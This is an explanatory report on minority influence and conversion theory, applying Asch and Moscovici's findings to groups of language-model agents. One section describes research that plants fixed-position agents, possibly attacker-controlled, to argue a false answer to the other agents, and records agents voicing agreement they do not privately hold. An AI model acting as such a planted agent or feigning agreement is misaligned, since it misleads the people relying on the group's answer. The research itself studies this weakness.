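# Minority influence and conversion theory in groups of AI agents

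## Public agreement, private belief and groups of AI agents

Minority influence occurs when a smaller part of a group shifts the majority towards its own position. Social psychologists have studied it in people since the late 1960s. According to the best-known account, the French psychologist Serge Moscovici's conversion theory, a minority that keeps to its position changes what the majority thinks in private, while a majority mostly gets people to agree in public.

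The same question now arises for groups of AI agents, which are programs built on language models. The agents in a group discuss a problem before settling on an answer, and developers hope they will catch each other's mistakes. But a few members may never change their position, for instance because an attacker controls them. To find out whether these members influence the others, and if so, whether they change only what the others say, researchers need to distinguish public from private agreement, as psychologists first did in experiments on majorities.

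### Asch's lines

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed groups of seven to nine male students a card with one line and a card with three lines of different lengths. The students took turns saying aloud which of the three matched the single line. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials these accomplices gave the same wrong answer. The one real subject sat second from the end, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

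People doing the task alone make errors less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that 123 subjects who faced the accomplices accepted the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did. The finding has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 people and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. An older meta-analysis they cite found an average of 25 per cent across 44 close replications.

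The size of the majority mattered only up to a point. Participants made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. Unanimity mattered a great deal. A single partner who gave correct answers cut the errors to a quarter. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the majority cut them to 9 per cent, and all the remaining errors matched the majority's line. The dissenter weakened the majority's influence without drawing anyone to the dissenting answer, so this was not minority influence in the sense above.

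Asch interviewed the subjects who yielded, and they varied in whether they believed what they had said. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others went along in order "not to spoil your results". The 36.8 per cent figure includes both groups.

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tried to separate public agreement from private belief. Fourteen subjects arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the accomplices went on speaking aloud. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the rate when subjects answered aloud. Asch did not conclude that a third of the original effect was conviction, because all but one of the fourteen assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheet with the others' answers. The written judgements therefore "were not private in the full sense".

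### Two reasons to agree

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named the two motives. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence is the acceptance of what they say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but a person can "say things which one disbelieves" because of normative influence, or learn from an opponent through informational influence.

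To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard put students behind partitions, where they pressed buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the answers of three others. Over 24 trials in which the majority was wrong, these anonymous students made 5.92 errors on average, compared with 7.08 for students who sat face to face with accomplices. Anonymity reduced the errors but left most of them. Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the remaining error to informational influence, since three people with normal eyesight choosing a different line is some evidence about which line is correct.

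In a third condition the answers were just as anonymous, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. Average errors rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Hiding people's answers from a group does not by itself remove their wish to go along with it.

Herbert Kelman, another American psychologist, found a way to test the difference between public conformity and private acceptance. Kelman (2006) looks back on two of these experiments in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*. In the first, schoolchildren heard a talk that went against their views on comic books and then wrote essays. Those under strong pressure, with a sure reward for agreeing, supported the speaker most in their essays, but those with a freer choice changed their attitudes most on a later questionnaire.

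The second experiment, from 1958, varied the speaker. Black college freshmen heard a recorded interview about school segregation and then filled in three questionnaires, only one of them under the speaker's surveillance. A speaker whose power came from control over rewards and punishments changed their answers only under surveillance, while one whose power came from credibility changed them on all three questionnaires. Kelman called the first kind of change compliance. The word now commonly means agreeing in public without changing one's private judgement, and this report uses it in that sense. Conversion is a change of private judgement towards a minority's position, often without public agreement.

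### Slug pellets and weedkiller

An example helps explain the remaining terms. Suppose a community garden has ten members. Eight use slug pellets, and the other two argue at every meeting that the garden should ban the pellets.

If one of those two gives in and starts defending pellets, that is majority influence. If Ruth, one of the eight, moves towards the ban, that is minority influence, which can take several forms. *Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016), traces the main distinction to Moscovici. Influence is *manifest* when it appears in the response that the source openly argued about, as when Ruth puts her hand up for the ban. It is *latent* when it appears only in private or on related questions, as when Ruth keeps her hand down but marks pellets as harmful on an unsigned form. She may have good reason to keep quiet, since siding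 openly with an unpopular pair has drawbacks. For the same reason, researchers sometimes ask again later, when nobody is thinking about the pair any more.

*Direct* influence is change on the issue the source spoke about, here pellets. *Indirect* influence is change on a related issue the source never mentioned, as it would be if Ruth also turned against weedkiller. Both pairs of terms can apply at once, so Ruth's unsigned answer about pellets is latent and direct, while her new view of weedkiller is latent and indirect. The weedkiller question is useful because someone merely humouring the pair would have little reason to change her mind about it.

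### How agents hold a discussion

A language model is a program that continues a text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues the text, and these don't change during the discussions described here. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which software passes it messages and it writes a message back. It may also have tools or a stored memory.

The software that runs the discussion keeps a shared record of messages. When an agent's turn comes, the software assembles a text containing the agent's instructions, the recent messages and a request to speak. This text is the agent's context, the only input the model has when it answers. The software then adds the model's message to the record, which makes the next agent's context slightly longer.

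Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, ran a typical version. Ten agents, named Alice to Jack and given traits such as historian or engineer, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. Each agent spoke once per round, in an order reshuffled every round, and read the previous five rounds plus anything already said in the current one. All ten ran on the same model, so they differed only in their instructions and their part in the conversation so far.

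Huang and colleagues write that "an agent's state is its context". A person who leaves a meeting half persuaded stays that way afterwards, but an agent in this set-up reads the record afresh each time. A message more than five rounds old has no further effect unless an agent has repeated it or reacted to it. An agent that restates its claim every round therefore keeps the claim in every agent's context.

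Making an agent of that sort takes a few lines of instruction. Huang and colleagues gave theirs a false answer to argue for whenever the topic came up, and told it to push back "politely but firmly" against doubt and not to invent citations. This is a fixed-position agent, one instructed never to change its stated position. It receives the instructions again at every turn, so it doesn't need the resolve that a human minority needs to withstand the group's disapproval. The other agents got only a name, a trait and an invitation to speak naturally, agree or disagree, with no warning about the fixed-position agent.

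### One message, one private answer

To find out what an agent would answer privately, the experimenter makes a separate call to the model. The software sends the agent's instructions and the recent conversation as before, adds a question, and keeps the reply out of the shared record. In the invented log below, three agents discuss which planet has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, but Nina, a fixed-position agent, argues for Saturn.

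| Round | Agent | Message the others can read | Private answer after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nina | It's Saturn, I'm confident of that. | (not asked) |
| 1 | Omar | I had Jupiter in mind, at just under ten hours. | Jupiter |
| 1 | Pavel | Interesting. What makes you so sure, Nina? | Jupiter |
| 2 | Nina | Saturn spins fastest, so its day is the shortest. | (not asked) |
| 2 | Omar | All right, Saturn works for me. | Jupiter |
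| 2 | Pavel | Those two are close, so it's worth comparing them. | Saturn |

Omar agrees in his messages but not in private, so he has complied. Huang and colleagues call this "performative endorsement". Pavel seems undecided in his messages but agrees in private, which they call "hidden infection". He has converted, at least if a private answer can stand for a private judgement. Huang and colleagues use another language model to label every message and private answer. They warn that it can easily miss an implicit endorsement in free conversation, so their counts of public agreement may be too low.

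Omar spoke before Pavel in round 2, but the private question came after both had spoken, so Omar's private answer could reflect something Pavel said. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* by making two calls on the same input, one for the public statement and one for the private answer. Their agents also post a recommendation in a set format, with at most one piece of evidence, so every message commits to an answer. In free conversation, an agent can ask a question or change the subject, as Pavel does, and it is not obvious whether that is concealment or ordinary chat.

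The studies also differ in the agents' starting beliefs. Huang and colleagues chose facts that a screening model often got right unaided. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the experimenter assigns 16 of 20 agents a private view and confirms that they hold it by asking them privately before the discussion. An agent that sticks to its private answer in that design may only be following its instructions.

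In one respect agents are much easier to study than people, because asking people for their own judgement first can change how they respond to the group. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, anonymous students averaged 5.92 errors, but only 1.38 when they wrote down their own judgement on a signed sheet for the experimenter before seeing the others'. Writing it on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial still reduced the average to 3.90. Asking an agent privately doesn't affect its later answers, because the reply never enters its context. Huang and colleagues could also use their saved logs to rebuild an agent's context at a given moment and ask it something else.

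How the agent interprets the question is less clear. Huang and colleagues ask for an answer based on "your knowledge and what was discussed", so an agent could simply report the discussion, and they do not mention in the question that the other agents will never see the reply. Mansuri and colleagues tell the agent that nobody will be shown its answer, but they still decline to claim that the answer is what the model believes.

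If Nina and a couple of allies were among ten agents and repeated "Saturn" throughout the discussion, the others might start saying Saturn while still answering Jupiter in private, as Omar did. Or, like Pavel, they might keep saying Jupiter but answer Saturn in private, which is roughly what conversion theory would predict for people. If a few agents never change position, do the others change what they say, what they privately answer, both or neither?

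## Conversion theory and the blue-green experiments

Conversion theory began as a criticism of conformity research. Most psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s explained influence by dependence, arguing that people go along with those they rely on for information and rewards. As Latane and Wolf explain in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (1981), a majority has the numbers, and usually the status and power, to make others depend on it. A minority has none of these, so it would have no influence if dependence were the only cause.

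Yet Galileo and the suffragettes did eventually persuade others. Experiments like Asch's could not show how, because the majority were accomplices instructed not to change their answers, and only the person who disagreed with them was free to change his mind.

Moscovici thought the problem lay in the theory as well as the experimental design. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, explain that researchers had taken a group's norms as given and studied how people adapt to them or deviate from them. Such a theory can explain how a group becomes more uniform, but not how it replaces one view with another, unless somebody powerful imposes the new one. Moscovici did not count that as influence. According to *Self categorization principles underlying majority minority influence*, he regarded power and influence as "alternative and opposed means" of changing behaviour,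 because only influence changes private attitudes.

Moscovici also had political dissidents in mind. He had felt like one himself as a young man in Romania, and as Marková recounts in *‘La dissidence d’un seul’*, he later wrote studies of the Soviet dissidents Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and Andrei Sakharov. While social psychologists during the Cold War mostly studied how to resolve conflicts, Moscovici was interested in people who start a conflict and keep it going. When he presented this work in Hungary in 1974, both Western and Soviet colleagues criticised it. Marková adds that firmness was only one condition of the dissidents' success, since a regime like Stalin's would not have tolerated them.

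Conversion theory is about how a minority that keeps to its position affects the people who laugh at it. Moscovici (1985), in *Innovation and minority influence*, recalled two cases of such laughter. After his main experiments, Asch reversed the set-up out of curiosity, and 14 or 15 real subjects laughed at a single accomplice who gave the wrong answer. When the psychologist Fritz Heider first presented his ideas, in Graz in 1921, all but one of his colleagues laughed and then left, but Heider kept to his position.

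### From disagreement to conversion

Ruth, one of the eight gardeners who use slug pellets, assumes the two who want a ban are wrong when they first speak up. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) write in *Studies in Social Influence* that people at first regard a minority's answer as "illegitimate, wrong, or contrary to common sense".

The pair then make the same case in June as they did in March (diachronic consistency), and neither undercuts the other (synchronic consistency). Ruth notices that they are sure of themselves and won't settle for a partial ban, though she doesn't come to see them as experts. In Moscovici's experiments, people usually credited the majority with competence but not the minority. Moscovici called the way people conduct themselves in a dispute their behavioural style, and he thought consistency was the most important style.

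A minority's consistency influences people through what they infer from it. For that reason, as Latane and Wolf note, Moscovici and others thought a minority's small size could even help it, because a small group stands out and people who put up with disapproval look committed. Moscovici and a co-author argued that one person could have more influence than a subgroup, because one person is bound to be more consistent. But according to Marková, Moscovici held that a behavioural style has no effect unless both sides share an understanding of what it means. For example, if Ruth knew that the pair were reading from a script, she would have little reason to be impressed by their consistency.

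Ruth now has a conflict that she can't settle in the usual ways. The others spend half of each meeting trying to persuade the pair, without success. She could still explain the disagreement away, perhaps by deciding that the two have a grudge against the chairman. Moscovici and Personnaz think the conflict is stronger when people have no such easy explanation, which is why Moscovici normally used two accomplices. If only one person calls a blue slide green, people can dismiss that person as eccentric or confused, but when two people say it, the slide itself may be part of the reason. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that one person can have more influence than several.

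So Ruth reads the packet and starts to pay attention to what the pellets do to the hedgehogs. This is validation, in which people check what the minority says against the thing it is about. Moscovici and Personnaz write that by trying to see what the minority sees, the majority begins "to see and understand as the minority would". Ruth still won't vote for the ban, because that would make her a deviant too, but her private view has changed.

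Ruth would react differently if eight members wanted the ban and she were one of two who used pellets. A view that eight people share already looks reasonable, so she would be bothered by disagreeing with the group. She would compare her position with theirs, and she could end the discomfort by voting with them without thinking about pellets at all. Her private opinion would stay the same. Moscovici and Personnaz had seen something like this in earlier experiments, where people who faced a majority mostly worried about why they saw the slides differently from everyone else, "without turning their attention to the stimulus itself".

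Conversion theory's weakest step is the claim that examining a thing leads people to agree with the minority about it. As Mugny and Pérez remark, "objects do not speak!" If the pellets turn out to be harmless, Ruth's research should leave her more confident in them. The problem is worse with blue slides, since a closer look should confirm that they are blue. Moscovici and Personnaz answer that people try to see what the minority saw rather than looking neutrally. That is plausible for a colour with a little green in it, but it is harder to imagine how it would work for a factual claim, such as that Saturn has the shortest day of any planet.

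Mugny and Pérez otherwise follow Moscovici closely, but they also doubt that comparison occurs only with majorities and validation only with minorities. Ruth would have no reason to keep her hand down unless she was comparing herself with the other members. In their view, both processes can occur whether the source is a majority or a minority, and researchers need to work out when comparison with a minority leads to validation.

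### What the theory predicts

The predictions depend on how and when researchers ask people for their view.

| What researchers measure | If the source is a majority | If the source is a minority |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer on the issue | Much agreement | Little or no agreement |
| Private answer on the issue | Little change from the original view | Change towards the minority |
| Answer after the source has gone | Agreement disappears | Change persists or first appears |
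| Answer on a related issue | Little or no change | Change in the direction the minority would favour |

Moscovici and Personnaz call compliance and conversion "mutually exclusive", which is a stronger claim than the theory requires. Minorities could change private judgements even if majorities did too, and the findings of a 1994 meta-analysis are closer to this view.

Some of these measures are better evidence of validation than others. A private question removes the embarrassment of siding with the minority, but people might still be copying the minority's answer. A delayed question has the same weakness, and Mugny and Pérez point out that people who change their answer after a delay may have used the time to think or may have forgotten who held the view.

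Mugny and Pérez prefer to measure indirect influence. In some of their experiments, a minority argued in favour of abortion, and the researchers also asked participants about contraception, which the minority had not mentioned. Participants who became more favourable to contraception had no statement about it to copy, so they had presumably worked out a broader principle behind the minority's position and accepted part of it.

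### Two people who see green

*Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969) reports the best-known test. Four female students and two accomplices sat in a row and judged the colour and brightness of 36 slides. All the slides were blue and differed only in brightness.

*Moscovici et al. (1969)*, a teaching summary of the experiment, describes the procedure in more detail. Each group first took a colour-vision test together. The test screened out anyone with poor colour vision and showed the participants that the two accomplices could see normally, so nobody could blame a "green" answer on bad eyesight. In 32 groups, with 128 real participants in total, the accomplices called every slide green.

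The participants answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent in control groups that had no accomplices. In another eleven groups the accomplices were inconsistent, calling 24 slides green and 12 blue in random order. Participants in those groups answered "green" only 1.25 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the control rate.

The inconsistent pair said "green" a third less often than the consistent pair, but drew 85 per cent fewer "green" answers from the other participants. The amount of repetition can't explain a difference that large by itself. Moscovici argued that the inconsistent pair no longer seemed committed to a view. Later work on patterned and flexible minorities complicates the idea that a minority has to give the same answer every time.

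In 12 of the 32 groups the accomplices sat side by side, and in the other 20 they sat apart so that the second would seem more independent of the first. The seating made no difference, even though two independent witnesses should be harder to dismiss. Participants also said "green" more often for the dim slides than for the bright ones, so they may have given way more readily when the colour was harder to judge.

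The public effect was small. Participants answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time on average, or on about three of the 36 slides. Only 32 per cent of participants yielded at all. If they gave all the "green" answers, they averaged nine or ten each. Asch's unanimous majority had won agreement more than four times as often. Despite the small effect, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux made the strong claim that a minority's consistency "insures the adoption of their point of view".

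### The colour disks

Conversion theory predicts a small public effect, so this result doesn't count against Moscovici, but his case depends heavily on the next part of the experiment. The experimenters told some participants that another researcher, who was interested in vision, wanted their help with an unrelated project. Ten groups took part. Cardboard screens separated the participants, who wrote down whether each disk in a series was blue or green.

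The experimenters showed participants 16 disks from a standard colour-vision test to find the threshold at which a person switches from answering "blue" to answering "green". Three were plainly blue, three were plainly green, and the ten in between could pass for either. Each disk appeared ten times in random order, so each participant made 160 judgements.

People who had sat with the consistent minority switched to "green" earlier than the control group and used the word for disks that people normally see as closer to blue. According to Butera and colleagues, those who had sat with the inconsistent minority showed no such shift. Moscovici and Personnaz add that participants who had never said "green" during the slides were more likely to call the disks green than those who had, which is the detail that best fits the theory.

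If people had only been humouring the accomplices, one would expect the reverse, with those who went along in public carrying a little of it over to the disks and those who held out carrying over nothing. Mugny and Pérez go further and suggest that resisting a minority in public may itself help cause the private change. But ten groups is only about 40 people, and the comparison splits them into those who yielded and those who did not, so it would take a larger experiment to be sure that the difference is real.

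### Two against four and four against two

The 1969 experiment had no majority condition, so it could not show that only minorities produced the shift. Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, added one. They used the same blue slides and groups of six, but some groups had four accomplices and two participants. Participants then took the disk test as before.

| Accomplices in the group of six | "Green" answers to the slides | Did the threshold shift? |
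|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.22% | (baseline) |
| Two, consistent | 10.07% | Yes |
| Two, inconsistent | 0.75% | No |
| Four, consistent | 40.16% | No |
| Four, inconsistent | 12.07% | No |

Moscovici and Lage describe consistency as the main factor behind the influence of both majorities and minorities, at least on what people said about the slides. But size also mattered a great deal. The consistent majority obtained four times as many "green" answers as the consistent minority, and even the inconsistent majority did slightly better in public than the consistent minority.

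The right-hand column is the main evidence for conversion theory. The four consistent accomplices got people to say "green" to two slides in five, but the disk test detected no effect after the slides were over. The two consistent accomplices changed far fewer public answers but did shift the threshold on the disk test. With the same laboratory task and the same false claim, majorities produced compliance, while a consistent minority produced something that looks like conversion.

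However, when the source grew from two people to four, the number of real participants fell from four to two. A participant facing the minority had three others beside her who mostly kept saying "blue", while a participant facing the majority had at most one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of how many people disagreed with a participant from the effect of how many agreed with her.

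### A change in perception or a borrowed word

Moscovici and Personnaz themselves raised a more basic doubt about the disk test. Participants who had sat with the consistent pair had heard obviously blue things called "green" 72 times. Minutes later they had to choose between "blue" and "green" for a disk that could reasonably be called either. They might have picked "green" because it was fresh in their minds, "without their perception of the color being altered in the slightest". Because the test paired new disks with an answer participants had just heard repeatedly, it only partly measured indirect influence.

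The 1976 experiment makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. Participants who faced the consistent majority heard "green" from twice as many people and said it four times as often themselves. If hearing or saying a word were enough to make it a habit, their threshold should have moved the most, but it didn't move detectably. It is also difficult to explain the 1969 results by practice in saying "green", because the shift was stronger among people who had never said it.

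Neither result rules out the explanation. People who had given in to a majority might have been relieved to go back to "blue" once they were alone, which could have cancelled out a verbal habit. An odd word might also be easier to remember when only two people use it. To address the problem, Moscovici and Personnaz devised a different measure, based on the afterimage people see after looking at a coloured slide. They still described the phenomenon as "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

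Whichever explanation is right, none of these measures shows what people were thinking about while they disagreed with the source. Conversion theory depends on what they were thinking about, because it attributes the private change to validation.

### What people attended to

Personnaz and Guillon (1985) studied this more directly in *Conflict and conversion*, using a discussion about abortion instead of coloured slides. In one condition, one participant who supported abortion faced three accomplices who opposed it. In the other, three participants who supported it faced one accomplice. The experimenters had fixed the accomplices' arguments in advance.

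They recorded each discussion, played it back to the participants and asked what they had been thinking and feeling at the time. They then classified each reply as positive or negative, and as concerning either the arguments or the relationship with the people making them. When participants faced a lone opponent, their negative thoughts and feelings focused more on the arguments and less on the relationship as the discussion went on. The opposite happened when they faced three opponents.

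This is what Moscovici expected, and the finding concerns an issue that people care about more than the colour of a slide. But the participants were reconstructing their thoughts from a recording, and people are not always good at that. Personnaz and Guillon themselves stress that people can change their judgements without being conscious of it. Thinking about an opponent's arguments also does not mean accepting them, particularly when the thoughts are negative. Someone who examines an argument closely to find fault with it may end up more opposed than before.

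Butera and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Gabriel Mugny in 1984, that came closer to testing whether a minority needs validation to have an effect. Mugny used a task like Asch's and added a measure of latent influence. Under ordinary instructions, the majority changed only people's open answers, and the minority had only latent influence. Mugny told other participants that the task involved optical illusions, and used a ruler to show them that lines that looked different were the same length.

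With that warning, the minority had no influence of either kind. Butera and colleagues suggest that people could now easily explain the disagreement by assuming that the minority's eyes had been deceived, so they had no reason to look for any truth in its answer. This fits Moscovici's view that a minority has to be difficult to dismiss. But under the same warning, the majority changed both the open answers and the latent measure, which may have happened because people thought their own eyes might be wrong.

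## The view that majorities and minorities work by the same process

In Mugny's optical-illusion experiment, a majority changed people's latent judgements as well as their open answers. This counts against the theory that majorities mostly obtain public agreement. Some psychologists concluded that minorities influence people by the same process as majorities. On their view, Ruth would respond to two people who want to ban slug pellets as she would to eight, only less strongly.

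Latane and Wolf argued for this view using social impact theory, which Latane had already applied to subjects such as restaurant tipping, help in emergencies and crowding in rats. They concluded that the difference between majority and minority influence is "purely quantitative".

### Strength, immediacy and number

Social impact theory compares social influence to physical forces such as light. A room is brighter when its lamps are more powerful, closer or more numerous. Similarly, the impact of other people depends on their strength (status, power or ability), their immediacy (how close they are in space or time) and their number. The three factors multiply, so each matters more when the others are large.

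Each extra person adds less than the one before, just as a second lamp makes less difference than the first. The formula for number is

I = sN^t

where I is impact, N is the number of sources, s is the impact of a single source in that situation, and t is an exponent below 1. If t is 0.5, impact grows with the square root of the number of sources, and it takes four people to have twice the effect of one.

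Latane and a colleague tested this on the Ohio State University campus. They asked 1,008 people to answer a questionnaire about local newspapers by signing under "Yes" or "No" for each question. Some forms already carried between one and twelve signatures, all in the same column. A single signature won over 20 per cent of the people who would otherwise have chosen the other column. The best-fitting curve was 24N^0.38, where N is the number of signatures, which gives 24 per cent for one signature and 62 per cent for twelve. The earlier signers were strangers who were not present, so fear of their disapproval is an unlikely explanation.

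These were unanimous majorities. To cover minorities, the theory adds that when several people face the same source, its impact is divided among them. Ruth should feel less pressure from the pair while seven others agree with her than she would alone. MacCoun (2012), in *The Burden of Social Proof*, writes the combined rule as

I = m(S/T)^x

where S is the number of sources, T is the number of targets, m sets the scale and x is again an exponent.

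The best evidence for division comes from research on helping. In one experiment, people pretended to drop coins or pencils by accident in lifts carrying between one and six bystanders. On the curve MacCoun fitted to the results, a bystander's chance of helping falls from about 50 per cent when alone to 25 per cent in a group of six. But leaving others to help a stranger is rather different from dividing the influence of a disagreement among the members of a group.

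Latane and Wolf found only one experiment that had systematically varied the size of a minority, by Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott (1977). It put six real participants with one to four accomplices, who called blue slides "blue-green". Three accomplices had significantly more influence than one or two, which counts against Moscovici's suggestion that one person can be more influential than a subgroup. Latane and Wolf found that a square-root curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line. They cautioned, however, that participants answered aloud, so everyone who gave in made the minority larger for the next person.

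### A curve with a slow start

If each source adds less influence than the one before, the first should matter most. But in Asch's experiment, the second and third opponents each added more errors than the first. Latane and Wolf suggest that Asch's students trusted their eyes so much that the first two opponents only brought them to the point where they might yield. This explanation is plausible, but their formula doesn't include such a threshold.

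The psychologists Tanford and Penrod proposed a curve that does allow for a slow start. They began with computer simulations of juries and, in 1984, described the results with an S-shaped curve of a kind often used for growth. In MacCoun's notation it is

I = m · exp(−4 · exp(−S^1.075/T))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and m is now the most influence that is possible in the situation. The original paper printed the exponent as 1.75. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, suspected a misprint for 1.175, while MacCoun uses a later correction to 1.075.

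With one target, a single source produces 23 per cent of the maximum, two produce 61 per cent, three 86 per cent and four 95 per cent. The second source adds the most, and a fifth would add little. The table compares the two formulas with Asch's results, using the constants that MacCoun found fitted those results best.

| Opponents | Errors in Asch's experiment | Social impact theory | Tanford and Penrod |
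|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 15% | 7% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 31.8% | 22% | 28% |

Tanford and Penrod's curve is clearly better here, but it does worse on the helping experiment and on a field experiment in which passers-by in New York copied people staring up at the sky. MacCoun calls the contest between such models "something of a stalemate".

Bond had already found that the choice of curve matters less than either side supposed. The meta-analysis combined 125 experiments in which one person faced a unanimous group in Asch's line task. For groups of two or more, none of the curves fitted much better than a straight line. In the 79 experiments with face-to-face groups and public answers, a straight line explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in conformity, social impact theory 7.8 per cent, and Tanford and Penrod's model 2.2 per cent. The curves had looked better in earlier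 work largely because it included people who faced one opponent or none.

Conformity can't keep rising in a straight line as majorities get larger, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. But two-thirds of the experiments used majorities of four or fewer, and only Asch went above nine, so there was little chance of seeing the increase level off. Bond doubts that a single curve exists, because fear of disapproval and trust in other people's eyesight may grow differently with the size of the majority. All of this evidence concerns majorities facing one person, and nobody has comparable data for minorities.

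### The blue slides by arithmetic

In Moscovici and Lage's 1976 experiment with blue slides, two consistent accomplices faced four participants in the minority condition, and four accomplices faced two participants in the majority condition. The ratio of accomplices to participants was therefore four times as high in the majority condition (2 compared with 0.5). The share of "green" answers was also about four times as high, at 40.16 per cent compared with 10.07 per cent. On this evidence, the public answers can be explained without a special process for minorities.

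This illustration uses only two points, and it fits Latane's theory less well than it appears to. Yielding rises exactly as fast as the ratio only if the exponent is 1, and the theory requires a lower one. An exponent of 0.5 predicts that "green" answers would only double, to about 20 per cent, while Tanford and Penrod's curve predicts a nearly sevenfold rise. The actual result falls between the two.

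The result also depends on how one counts. If the impact is shared only among the others on a participant's side (three against the minority, one against the majority), the ratio rises sixfold and the exponent comes out at 0.77, which social impact theory allows. For a participant who sees herself as undecided, Latane and Wolf suggest subtracting the minority's impact from the majority's instead of dividing. Because the calculation can be done in several ways, a rough match is only weak support for the theory.

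A better test would change the number of sources while keeping the number of targets the same. Groups of AI agents raise the same issue, because increasing the number of fixed-position agents from one to three without changing the group's size leaves two fewer agents that could be influenced.

### What the ratio leaves unexplained

The inconsistent minority in the 1976 experiment made up the same share of the group as the consistent one, but had no measurable influence on what participants said. Social impact theory could explain this by treating inconsistent people as weaker sources, but because the theory multiplies strength by its other factors, inconsistency should then reduce a majority's influence by the same proportion as a minority's. Inconsistency reduced participants' "green" answers by 93 per cent when the source was a minority and by 70 per cent when it was a majority.

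One could repair the theory by adding a threshold, as Latane and Wolf did for Asch's results. Two inconsistent people might have too little impact to make anybody doubt what they see, while four have enough. That would fit the results, but the theory still wouldn't explain why consistency matters so much, whereas Moscovici proposed that people infer commitment from it.

The single-process view also has to rely heavily on strength to explain MacCoun's examples from mock juries. When a jury began evenly divided and the judge's instructions required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", the jurors who favoured acquittal usually won. When jurors were told to decide only which side had the better evidence, that advantage disappeared. The two sides were equal in number in both cases, so the difference came from what counted as a good enough argument.

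The private shift is a bigger problem. If four people have more impact than two, they should have moved the threshold on the disk test further, but Moscovici and Lage found a shift only with the consistent pair. Latane and Wolf admitted that their theory does not specify "when the public or overt expression of an opinion will become private". They also doubted that the pattern was real, citing two 1980 studies that had failed to confirm it.

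A theory of how much influence occurs can reasonably leave out the mechanism. But if it doesn't cover private change, it can replace only half of Moscovici's theory.

Bond's meta-analysis has mixed evidence on private answers. In ten experiments, people sat in separate booths and believed the others would not see their answers. Larger majorities obtained more agreement, and agreement rose more with each added majority member than it did when people in booths answered publicly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that majorities obtain only public compliance. But in four experiments where people sat face to face with the majority and answered privately, larger majorities obtained less agreement. Bond suggests that a big unanimous group may make people suspicious, or that people under strong pressure may assert their independence once they can do so safely, but four experiments are too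 few to settle the question.

### Many supporters as a sign of truth

Another single-process account, the objective-consensus approach, does explain private change and attributes it to majorities. Mackie tested this approach in 1987 and developed it with Kruglanski in 1990. If one gardener says that pellets kill hedgehogs, Ruth can put it down to a grudge or a bad experience. If eight gardeners reach the same conclusion independently, personal quirks are a less likely explanation, and the conclusion is more likely to be true.

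People might accept the majority's view as a shortcut, without thinking about it, which would produce the shallow agreement that Moscovici expected. But they might also think harder, on the assumption that so many people must have had some reason for their opinion. Most people assume that others share their views, so they are surprised when a majority disagrees, whereas they expect a minority to disagree and can ignore it.

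In Mackie's four experiments, as described by Butera and colleagues, all the participants mildly or strongly agreed that the United States should maintain a military balance in the Western hemisphere. They listened to the same recorded discussion, in which one speaker gave four arguments for this position and another gave four equally persuasive arguments against it. Mackie then told some of them that most students supported the position and a minority opposed it, and told the others the reverse.

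Mackie's participants gave their opinions privately, on the issue itself and on a related one, and answered again a week later. They also wrote down what they remembered of the discussion, and judges coded these notes for favourable and unfavourable reactions. People who learned that the majority disagreed with them moved towards the majority on both issues, and the change lasted the week. People who learned that only a minority disagreed showed no comparable change. Conversion theory predicts private, lasting and indirect change from minorities, but Mackie found all three with majorities.

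The evidence that thinking caused the change is weaker. People who changed more also wrote more about the majority's arguments, but they might have recalled those arguments because they had come to agree with them. Baker and Petty used a better method in 1994, giving some students strong arguments and others weak ones. A reader who is paying attention should find weak arguments less convincing. Argument quality mattered more with majority than with minority backing when the message proposed higher tuition fees, but the reverse was true when it proposed lower fees. Students apparently read more carefully when the level of support surprised them, so majorities do not always get more thought.

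De Vries, de Dreu and colleagues (1996), in *Majority and minority influence*, accept that majority support is enough to make people think carefully about a message. They argue that people think as carefully about a minority's message only when it is difficult to neglect. This gives consistency a role that it lacks in social impact theory, because people who raise the same objection at every meeting are hard to ignore.

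### The reply from Moscovici's side

Martin and Hewstone, who were more sympathetic to conversion theory, responded with the same method in *Majority versus minority influence*. They compared strong and weak arguments from a majority or a minority. In their first experiment, a minority's strong arguments persuaded people more than its weak ones, which indicates that people had read the minority's message carefully.

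Martin and Hewstone thought earlier studies had disagreed because they used different topics. Butera and colleagues report that participants thought more about a majority's message than a minority's when it argued for a single European currency, which went against their personal interests, but more about a minority's when it argued for legalising voluntary euthanasia, which did not. This explains the tuition-fee results well. It explains Mackie's results less clearly, because the participants may not have had a personal stake in the military balance of a hemisphere.

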